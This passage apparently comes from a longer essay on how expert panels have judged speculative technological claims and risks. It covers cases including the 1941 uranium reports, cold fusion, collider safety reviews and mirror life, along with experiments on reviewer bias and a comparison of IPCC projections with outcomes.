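The US National Academy of Sciences wrote three reports on uranium in 1941. Its president, Frank Jewett, had asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton whether the uranium work deserved more money and "more pressure". In May the committee said yes, at least for the next six months. Its *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed three military uses. The first was scattering radioactive material over enemy territory from aircraft, which might be possible, but not before 1943. The second was powering ships. The third was bombs, which the committee did not expect before 1945.

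The May committee considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. This was a serious limitation, because slow neutrons take so long to reach the next nucleus that the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. Vannevar Bush, who organised the government's wartime research, then had a reconstituted committee review the plans from an engineering standpoint. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that committee endorsed the May report on 11 July. Bush was disappointed, but a few days later he received a draft of the MAUD report, with its calculation for fast neutrons.

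By November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences' committee was describing a bomb of "superlatively destructive power". It called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The committee put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The range was wide because the physicists did not know how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Their two candidate values differed by a factor of six, which changed the critical radius by a factor of three and the mass by a factor of 27, from about 3 to 90 kilograms. The committee expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. It estimated that a separation plant would cost $50–100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million.

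Compton and four colleagues (William Coolidge, Ernest Lawrence, John Slater and John Van Vleck) approved both the May report and the November one, so the verdict did not change because sceptics had been replaced. By November the committee had to consider an explosion in uranium-235 specifically, and it had better evidence on fast neutrons and on separating uranium. It also made its own judgements rather than simply copying the British. It thought that a bomb would do only about a tenth as much damage as its energy suggested, and openly disagreed with a British calculation on this point.

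Politics probably helped too. Bush had described the British findings to Roosevelt some weeks before the November report, so the committee was endorsing an idea that already had powerful supporters. The Uranium Committee had been much slower. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew from Britain that August, said Briggs had locked the MAUD papers in a safe without showing them to its other members.

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, three years and nine months after the November report. The bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The Academy was right about the date, but the whole project cost about $2 billion, at least fifteen times its estimate. The cautious May committee had also been closer on the date than MAUD.

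The American reviewers therefore lost some months by considering the wrong kind of bomb, but they did not wrongly dismiss the idea. They may have worried less than usual about respectability, because the reviews were secret and no member risked public ridicule for taking the idea seriously. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first also made it much easier to justify spending money on an uncertain weapon.

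### Beam weapons against missiles

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Many people expected such a defence to rely heavily on lasers and particle beams, but physicists disagreed sharply about whether it could. That November the American Physical Society (APS) authorised a study. The APS is a professional body, so this was not strictly an official review, but Pentagon officials encouraged it and gave the study group classified information.

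The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* describes the gap between what engineers had achieved by 1987 and what a defence against missiles would require. The study group's fifteen members knew the technology well. Its co-chairmen were Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, and Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy. Other members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Military Academy.

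| Component | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100-fold in power |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000-fold in power |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000-fold in pulse energy |
| Electron beam guided by a laser | 95 metres | More than 10,000-fold in distance |
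| Mirror that corrects for the atmosphere | Fewer than 100 moving elements | At least 100-fold in number of elements |

If a laser's power doubled every two years, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years and a ten-thousandfold gain about 27. But the components depended on one another, so all the improvements were needed together. The group also thought it highly questionable whether satellites carrying the equipment would survive an attack.

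The APS group wrote that it had too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and that even in the best circumstances an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research. The 2006 nanotechnology committee reached a similar verdict, but the APS group identified each technical gap and its size, so later readers could check whether the gaps had closed.

The government was able to influence what the public read of the group's study. The group submitted what it considered an unclassified text in September 1986, but the Pentagon's missile-defence office considered roughly half of it classified, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. In March 1987 the office returned a version with cuts that the group thought had damaged the study's integrity. The two sides negotiated, and the group got some of the deleted material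 restored before the text came out in April.

Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the study too pessimistic. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he criticised it on ten technical issues, and the study's chairmen answered each one. Both sides had something to gain, since Canavan's laboratory worked on beam weapons and physicists who built lasers could benefit from a call for ten more years of research.

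Later events have supported the APS's judgement. Its next study, in 2003, covered both rockets and lasers for hitting missiles during launch, and concluded that none of the concepts would be viable for the foreseeable future, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). In 2010 an airborne laser did destroy a short-range test missile as it climbed, but the Pentagon soon ended the programme. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports wide agreement that lasers able to disable intercontinental missiles during launch will not be feasible within the 15 years it considers. A 3-megawatt laser on an aircraft might be powerful enough, but the Army was still seeking lasers of 100 to 300 kilowatts for much easier targets.

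The same society wrote all three studies, so it was partly judging its own work, but the 2025 group also cites defence officials who consider current lasers very far from adequate. The lack of such weapons is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missile-defence office had begun to favour interceptor rockets during the 1987 study. Even so, the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence, so a promising laser would probably have received funding.

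### Cold fusion

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so fusing them normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, at the University of Utah, announced that they had fused deuterium nuclei in a jar by passing an electric current through heavy water, which contains this hydrogen isotope, using a palladium electrode. They measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Within hours, laboratories around the world were trying to repeat the experiment.

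The Secretary of Energy asked his department's Energy Research Advisory Board to assess the claim. Harvard physicist Norman Ramsey and nuclear chemist John Huizenga co-chaired the board's panel of more than twenty members, mostly chemists and physicists. There was reason to worry that the panel was one-sided, because one member, Steven Koonin, had already attacked the Utah work in public and no prominent supporter of it was included.

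The evidence against the claim was nevertheless strong, because fusion makes products that can be measured. For each watt of heat, the known deuterium reactions should make about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, along with plenty of detectable radiation. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than those reactions would produce at the heat they claimed. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), no experiment had yielded fusion products that matched the claimed heat, and most laboratories had found no extra heat.

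The panel concluded in November that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive". It advised against special funding or new research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It admitted that it could not disprove every claim. Supporters said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could always attribute a failed replication to the effect being absent that day.

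The panel handled this speculative claim fairly. It asked researchers to look for heat and fusion products in the same cell, exchange materials and use better calorimeters, the instruments that measure heat. A real effect should have passed those tests, and none of them required building a power station. The panel also estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments, so scientists had tested the idea before rejecting it.

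Most scientists then lost interest in cold fusion. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who kept working on it, told Scientific American that the scientific community had decided it "was basically dead". In 2004 the Energy Department agreed to review the evidence again. ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) shows that the reviewers met the proponents in August and that the department published its conclusions in December. The reviewers were about evenly divided on whether the extra heat was real, but most did not think anyone had shown that it came from nuclear reactions. Their recommendations were much like those of the 1989 review.

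Google later paid for a more ambitious attempt to test cold fusion, which Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019. About 30 researchers spent several years and roughly $10 million testing several versions of the claim. They found no evidence of cold fusion, though they did learn more about how palladium absorbs hydrogen. The result is especially useful because the researchers had hoped to find something and had the money to look properly.

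The 1989 rejection of cold fusion has held up for 37 years, but it did not prevent later research. In 2023 ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, announced $10 million for eight projects on the subject. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that loading palladium with extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by about 15%. But the group fired energetic deuterium ions into the metal, which is not the process claimed in 1989, and the apparatus consumed far more energy than it produced.

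### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together. Answering a magazine reader's question, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual kinds. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his answer set off a surge of media inquiries.

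Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Wilczek was one of them, and another, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the new collider. They had the right expertise, but they were reviewing a machine built for their own field. They concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that "well-established physical laws" firmly excluded a catastrophe, and saw no reason to delay the collider.

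They argued on theoretical grounds that strangelets probably do not exist in a dangerous form and that a collider would be a poor place to make them. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are natural high-energy particles, have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by another team, made a similar case but acknowledged that someone could always propose a special kind of strangelet that the argument would not rule out.

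Their numbers did not entirely support their confidence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, reports that under one set of assumptions the four physicists could show only that the probability was below one in 5,000. They called this "a comfortable margin of error". For six billion people, a one-in-5,000 risk would mean 1.2 million expected deaths. After Adrian Kent, a physicist outside the group, pointed out problems, they lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped offering an opinion on what risk was acceptable. These were upper limits under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the physicists' best estimate would have been much lower. But deciding what risk is acceptable is a policy judgment, which they were not qualified to make.

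CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same worry about its Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 a review by five physicists, four of them from CERN, again relied largely on cosmic rays. Critics had reasonably objected that tiny black holes made by cosmic rays might fly harmlessly through the Earth, whereas slower ones made by a collider might stay and grow. Two physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, yet these stars have survived. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the two, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

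Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a number at face value. A scientific argument gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument itself is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

Suppose reviewers calculate a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that their argument has a serious flaw, and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total is

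10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reviewers' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reviewers improved their calculation until the answer was 10⁻⁴⁰, the reader's total would still be about one in a million.

A separate argument for safety helps much more. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The contribution from flaws then drops to one in a billion. But if both arguments rest on a common assumption, the second might fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, and the contribution would be one in ten million. This is a good reason to prefer reviewers with different training and employers.

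Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it wrongly, or the calculations may contain a mistake. If the theory, model and calculations have probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% of being sound, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Those figures are illustrative, but errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. In the hospital studies they cite, about 1–2% of drug administrations had the wrong dose. They also cite an estimate that 0.1–1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

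The formula's weak point is *P*(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A bad proof that a bridge is safe does not mean that the bridge will fall. If the reader in the example had also put this chance at one in a billion, the total would have stayed at one in a billion. Retraction rates are not a good guide to this chance, because the flaws in most flawed papers do not reverse the conclusion. The formula requires a number that the review left out, but gives the reader little help in choosing it.

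Very confident claims of danger need the same correction as very confident claims of safety, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose someone argues that a technology is 99% certain to cause a disaster. A reader who gives the argument an even chance of being sound, and would put the danger at 1% if the argument is unsound, should arrive at 50%.

The Brookhaven collider has run since 2000 and CERN's has produced collisions since 2009, and neither has caused harm beyond ordinary industrial accidents. We can learn very little about the reviews from this. Even if the risk had been one in 50,000, the world would have had a 99.998% chance of surviving, and if it had not survived, nobody would have been left to discover the error.

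### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a few laboratories had hoped to eventually build a whole mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences. Natural predators of bacteria might also be unable to eat it.

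An international group of 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024 and published a long technical report. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believed nobody was now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

Official bodies responded quickly. The National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published a record of it, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Research institutions in France and Britain also held meetings. The policy research organisation RAND went further and proposed a plan for prevention. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* cites experts who thought mirror life could arrive within the next few decades.

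The hearing came a little later than it seems, because two earlier warnings had little effect. In *Opening remarks* at the workshop, Smith (2025) recalled a 1992 letter in *Science* about mirror life's "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. The same concern appeared in a magazine article in 2010. In 1992, though, the technology was so distant that waiting was probably reasonable.

The event was also a workshop, on the science, benefits, risks and possible governance of mirror biology, and not a consensus study, which would have had a committee with its own findings and recommendations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked for the workshop, and the people who wrote the warning had been convening meetings through the Fund. Smith, who gave the opening remarks, also came from the Fund. Critics would have objected if a chemical company had arranged a workshop like this on the safety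 of its own product. The arrangement does not make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to want a consensus study with a different sponsor.

Several things may explain why mirror life got more attention than molecular manufacturing did. The people who gave the warning were established biologists, and some were giving up their own research goals, which made them more credible than an outsider who had written a book. A pause also required giving up little, because no large industry or funding programme depended on making mirror bacteria. The evidence was also more concrete, since researchers can test how natural enzymes and immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. The first explanation could reflect deference to respectability, and the other two good judgment, but we can't tell from one case which made the difference.

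Nobody knows whether the warning is correct. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes mirror life as hypothetical and says the bacteria "might" evade immune systems. If everyone refrains from creating them, the outcome will look the same whether or not the danger was real. Overly broad restrictions would also hinder work on mirror molecules, which resist digestion by the body's enzymes and could make longer-lasting drugs.

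### What five cases can show

| Claim | Best evidence at the time | Reviewers' verdict | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb is practicable | Calculated critical mass, with an uncertain measurement behind it | Limited support in May 1941, endorsement in November | Correct on the date, far too low on cost |
| Beams can stop missiles | Working devices 100 to 100,000 times too weak | Too early to decide, with a decade or more of research needed | No such defence |
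| Fusion occurs in a jar | Disputed heat, with far too few fusion products | Not persuasive | Rejection has held up |
| A collider could destroy the Earth | Theory and the survival of stars and the Moon | Excluded | No disaster, which was likely anyway |
| Mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe | Known biology and tests on separate molecules | Taken seriously, no consensus verdict | Unknown |

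Reviewers did best when a claim implied something they could measure before the finished technology existed. The critical mass depended on how readily neutrons split uranium, and fusion had to leave tritium or helium behind. The 2006 nanotechnology committee could have asked for similar measurements, such as how often a single reaction fails in a thousand attempts. But claims with measurable parts may be easier for any panel to judge.

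None of the five reviews clearly dismissed a claim that proved true, but this should not reassure us, because the sample is tiny and limited to the few famous reviews that any search would find. Only the cold fusion panel clearly rejected a claim that later experiments could test. The APS study reached no verdict, and the collider reviews would look successful whether the risk was negligible or merely small. Even if three in ten rejections were wrong, any one rejection would still have a 70% chance of holding up.

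The cases are also hard to compare. The uranium reviewers were protected by wartime secrecy, while the cold fusion panel worked in front of television cameras. If a panel's rejection of a claim discouraged further experiments, any mistake may have gone undiscovered, and the case would not appear in a list like this one. To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, researchers need to check all of an institution's predictions against the outcomes, as they have done with some climate assessments.

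## Experiments on how expert reviewers treat novelty, prestige and criticism

When a panel rejects an outsider's unusual idea, it is hard to tell from the record whether the members disliked the outsider, distrusted the idea because it was unusual, or found real flaws in it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving similar reviewers the same work and changing one thing, such as the name on it. Most of these experiments were done at medical schools and journals, which handle enough proposals and papers for a fair comparison.

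### Novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in an American medical school's grant competition for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, including many who had never published on the subject, and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, and the average score was 5.7.

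Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, we can be fairly confident that familiarity with the subject caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more problems.

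Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for topic, length, the applicant's record and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more ordinary proposals, a small increase in novelty raised the score.

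The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on familiarity, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The simple correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the large penalty appears only after the adjustments. The adjusted analysis covered 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each, so a few unusual proposals could have shifted the estimate. Adding more controls hardly changed it, which is reassuring.

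Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists were harsher than more distant reviewers on novel and ordinary proposals alike. They found no sign that specialists were especially hard on novel work in their own field, as one might expect if such work could make their knowledge obsolete. But the estimate was very imprecise. The data are compatible with the gap between close and distant reviewers being anywhere from 1.7 points wider to 2.5 points narrower for the most novel proposals than for the least novel, so the study could easily have missed a moderate prejudice of this kind.

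A lower score for novelty is a mistake only if novel projects turn out better than their scores imply. Suppose 5% of novel projects succeed, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, but each novel success is worth five times as much as an ordinary one. The novel projects are then worth two and a half times as much on average, so a reviewer scoring impact should prefer them, even though each one will probably fail. Boudreau and colleagues did not track what the projects achieved, and they acknowledge that novelty may bring worse results on average.

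Studies of finished papers, by contrast, suggest that journals favor novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It classed manuscripts as novel if they cited journals that other papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a sizeable advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32%. Editors seem to account for much of this advantage, since they sent novel papers out for review more often, while reviewers' recommendations had no strong connection with novelty overall.

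The same journals rewarded conventional papers even more, accepting the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. A paper can be both novel and conventional if its reference list is mostly ordinary but includes a few unusual combinations.

Teplitskiy and colleagues did not run an experiment, so novel papers may have differed from others in ways they could not measure. Still, one plausible reason for the contrast with grant proposals is that the writer of a finished paper can persuade a sceptic with results, whereas an applicant has only an argument. People who propose a speculative technology are usually in the applicant's position, so the medical school's competition is the closer comparison, even though its evidence on novelty is weaker.

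### Seeing what other reviewers think

Members of a committee also react to one another. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), using two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, on a scale of eight or nine points, and then saw a range of scores that the experimenters had made up but attributed to other reviewers. The reviewer could then change the original score.

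Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

The design may explain part of this difference. Reviewers who had given top marks could not see higher scores, and they had plenty of room to lower their own. Reviewers who had given middling scores could have seen either higher or lower ones. They lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap of 0.07 is about the size of the statistical uncertainty in either figure. It grew to 0.16 when Lane and colleagues compared reviewers who had started from the same score, and to 0.40 when they compared each reviewer's reactions to different proposals, though the last comparison used fewer data. The experiments leave little doubt that reviewers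 move towards other people's opinions, but it is less certain that criticism moves them more than praise does.

Suppose a committee of ten has to choose between a proposal that divides its members and one that they all consider fairly good. Assume that members of each camp adjust their scores by the average amounts in the experiments after seeing the other camp's scores, and that members who already agree keep theirs.

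| | Divisive proposal | Uncontroversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Five 8s and five 3s | Six 5s and four 6s |
| Average before members see other scores | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| Average afterwards, if scores fall by 0.76 or rise by 0.45 | 5.35 | 5.40 |
| Average afterwards, if scores fall by 0.63 or rise by 0.56 | 5.47 | 5.40 |

With the larger asymmetry, the divisive proposal loses its lead even though nobody has learned anything new about it, while with the smaller one it still wins. A committee that has to agree on a text may go through many such rounds. If the two camps kept moving by 0.76 and 0.45 until they met, they would settle on about 4.9. If they moved by 0.63 and 0.56, they would settle on about 5.4, level with the other proposal. No one has tested whether reviewers keep moving like this, so the calculation shows only how a small asymmetry could add up.

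The drop may be justified. In the second competition, Lane and colleagues asked reviewers to explain their final scores. Among comments from reviewers who had seen scores lower than their own, 85% discussed the proposal itself, such as its design or feasibility, compared with 74% among those who had seen higher scores and 62% among those who had seen similar ones. Lower scores apparently made reviewers look harder for flaws, some of which were presumably real. The problem is that higher scores did less to make them look harder for strengths.

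Lane and colleagues also identified 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 of these cases and raised them in 14, and with these changes four in ten of the winning proposals would have lost their awards. But the experimenters did not measure how risky the losing proposals were or what became of them, so the question in the paper's title remains open.

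A divisive idea can also lose when reviewers' scores are averaged. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funding agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, and argue, plausibly, that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. In the medical school's competition, however, reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others. Those proposals lost because reviewers generally scored them low, so a rule that favoured divisive proposals would not have rescued them.

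### The name on the paper

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of prestige using a real finance paper by two economists at the same American university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua was early in his career. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Smith and Inoua also helped run the experiment.

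The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who agreed to read the paper before seeing any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |

These differences are very large for reviews of the same text. In ordinary reviewing, though, people often see the author's name before they agree to review. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and his disadvantage relative to an anonymous author was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, although Smith's advantage remained.

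A good record is evidence about later work, so it can be reasonable for a reader without time to check every step to trust a laureate more than a stranger. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave better marks for whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate, both of which they could have checked in the paper.

The experiment does not show which group judged the paper correctly. Smith's readers may have been too generous to a weak paper, or the others too harsh on a strong one. Prestige can therefore lead people to accept a false warning or dismiss a true one, depending on which side the famous person takes. In the dispute over assemblers, Smalley, the Nobel laureate, was on the side of dismissal. Someone could test the effect of his prestige by giving chemists the Drexler–Smalley letters without the names, though many would now recognise them.

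Huber and colleagues tested one manuscript, one laureate and one journal, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere, though it probably runs in the same direction. The journalist Henry, in *Study*, describes an experiment that Kanu Okike and colleagues published in 2016, in which reviewers for an orthopaedic journal were more likely to recommend a mock paper when it carried distinguished names than when it was anonymous. Authors may be well aware of this advantage. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers about 156,000 submissions to 57 journals, reports that when a physics publisher encouraged people to submit anonymously, those with more prestige were less likely to do so.

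### Unconventional treatments and unwelcome results

In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow published an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of respectability. They wrote a short report of an imaginary trial of an appetite suppressant at a nonexistent institute in Vienna. They made two versions, identical except that the treatment was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, in one and homeopathic sulphur in the other. They then asked for reviews on the notepaper of a nutrition journal that Garrow edited. According to Geoff Watts in Times Higher Education, one regular reviewer rang up to ask why colleagues had received slightly different versions of the paper.

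Reviewers rated the homeopathic version as significantly less important, but they scored the two versions about equally on eight qualities, including method and reliability. This suggests that they disliked the treatment but found nothing wrong with the trial. Garrow was surprised that the overall difference was so small, and thought a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of publication.

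The team approached 398 reviewers, but fewer than half replied and only 141 forms were usable. The experiment underestimated the prejudice if reviewers who despised homeopathy threw the paper away, but overestimated it if they were the ones who took the trouble to complain.

Green raised a more basic objection in *Biased Reviewers?*, asking whether there had been any rational reason to use the unconventional treatment. Previous evidence should affect how much we believe a trial. Suppose a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time. A positive result would raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to 94%, but would raise it only from 1% to about 14% for a homeopathic remedy. A reviewer would therefore be right to trust the homeopathy trial less.

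However, this defence does not quite fit what reviewers were asked, because the lowest importance rating was "trivial even if true". If homeopathic sulphur really suppressed appetite, chemists and doctors would have a lot to explain, and the paper would be far more important than one about another diet drug. Some reviewers may have used the importance score to express disbelief. An official panel can make the same mistake if it treats a claim as unimportant because it seems unlikely.

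Reviewers also judge methods partly by results. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues. They gave each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it. This bias favours exciting claims, so it could work against respectability bias when a review panel sees a dramatic finding.

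In *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira*, the psychiatrist recalls an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. They were divided among several versions of the manuscript, so each group was small, but the experiment suggests that a point of view, which the Academies do not count as a conflict of interest, can affect how a member reads the evidence.

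### From grant proposals to one large claim

The latest broad survey of this research is more favourable to expert review than the individual experiments are. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) found 52 published experiments on working review systems up to 2025. Many changes to procedure affected reviewers' effort or participation but had little effect on their judgments. The choice of reviewers had more effect. Boudreau, who also led the medical school experiment, concludes that review is better at screening out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and that the evidence does not show that review is highly ineffective.

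Boudreau's survey leaves out working papers and conference proceedings. If journals prefer positive findings, as Emerson's experiment suggests, they may have published too few of the experiments that looked for bias and found none. These experiments also do not measure the true quality of the work, as the survey notes. They can therefore show that a name changes a verdict, but seldom whether the change made the verdict worse.

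A grant reviewer may read fifteen short proposals alone, while an official panel spends months on one subject, questions witnesses and has to defend its text to outside reviewers. The extra time should weaken first impressions, including those made by a name. But a panel can't hide who made a famous claim, and its members know one another and may worry about looking gullible. Lane's reviewers were anonymous and saw only numbers, whereas panel members can hear their colleagues' reasons. Those reasons can be more persuasive than a number, but members can also answer bad ones.

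The finding about familiarity probably carries over best, because it concerns what specialists notice when they read. But it isn't a simple guide to choosing a panel. Replacing chemists with people from more distant fields could make a panel kinder to molecular manufacturing without making it more accurate, since chemists may be harsher just because they see more of the problems.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict when the subject is a danger. In a grant competition, negative information counts against the proposal. When a panel reviews a warning, both a colleague's doubts about the argument and the prospect of a catastrophe are negative. Members may dismiss a true warning if they focus mostly on weaknesses in the argument, or endorse a false one if they focus mostly on what could go wrong with the technology. We can't tell from the grant experiments which tendency would dominate.

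Mistaken rejections also have different consequences. An author whose paper one journal rejects can send it to another, and a funder that judges hundreds of proposals can tolerate losing some good ones. A claim that an official panel rejects may not get another review for years. The US Energy Department took fifteen years to review cold fusion a second time.

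## Assessments and forecasts compared with later outcomes

Later events can show whether an assessment was right if its predictions were precise enough to check, whereas experiments on reviewers seldom can. Researchers compare an institution's predictions with the outcomes and count how many were too high and how many were too low.

Every forecaster misses sometimes, so the pattern matters more than any single miss. If a panel's central estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all of ten outcomes exceed them is 1 in 1,024. A long run of misses on one side therefore suggests that the estimates are biased, but it doesn't identify the cause. The panel may fear ridicule, have left out a physical process, or have trusted an old trend for too long.

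That calculation treats the ten predictions as independent tests, which they seldom are. Ten forecasts about a melting ice sheet can all be too low because of one mistake about how ice moves. As a rough rule, if the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r*, the forecasts contain as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to only about 2.0.

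### Climate projections and the fear of drama

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that summarises climate research for governments, has published projections since 1990. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that the IPCC is biased towards caution, though its critics often accuse it of alarmism. They think scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and they called this "erring on the side of least drama". They drew on several earlier comparisons between projections and measurements.

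| Quantity | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1993–2006 | Under 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year |
| Global temperature, first 16 years after 1990 | A range (2001 report) | Up 0.33°C, in the upper part of the range |
| Global temperature and sea level | Central estimates in the first report | Both rose less than projected |
| Summer Arctic sea ice, 2007 | Slower retreat in every model assessed for the 2007 report | A record low |
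| Heat taken up by the surface ocean, 1963–2003 | Earlier calculations | 50% more than expected |

The evidence for a general bias is weaker than it looks in the table. Water expands as it warms, so the errors on ocean heat and sea level partly overlap. Two of the comparisons also used much of the same data, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. Temperature, which most of the other quantities depend on, rose roughly as the later reports had projected. On hurricanes, the IPCC's 2007 judgement was close to that of a later group of ten experts with a wide range of views. The IPCC clearly underestimated how fast ice would melt and seas would rise, but that may reflect one or two mistakes rather than a general bias.

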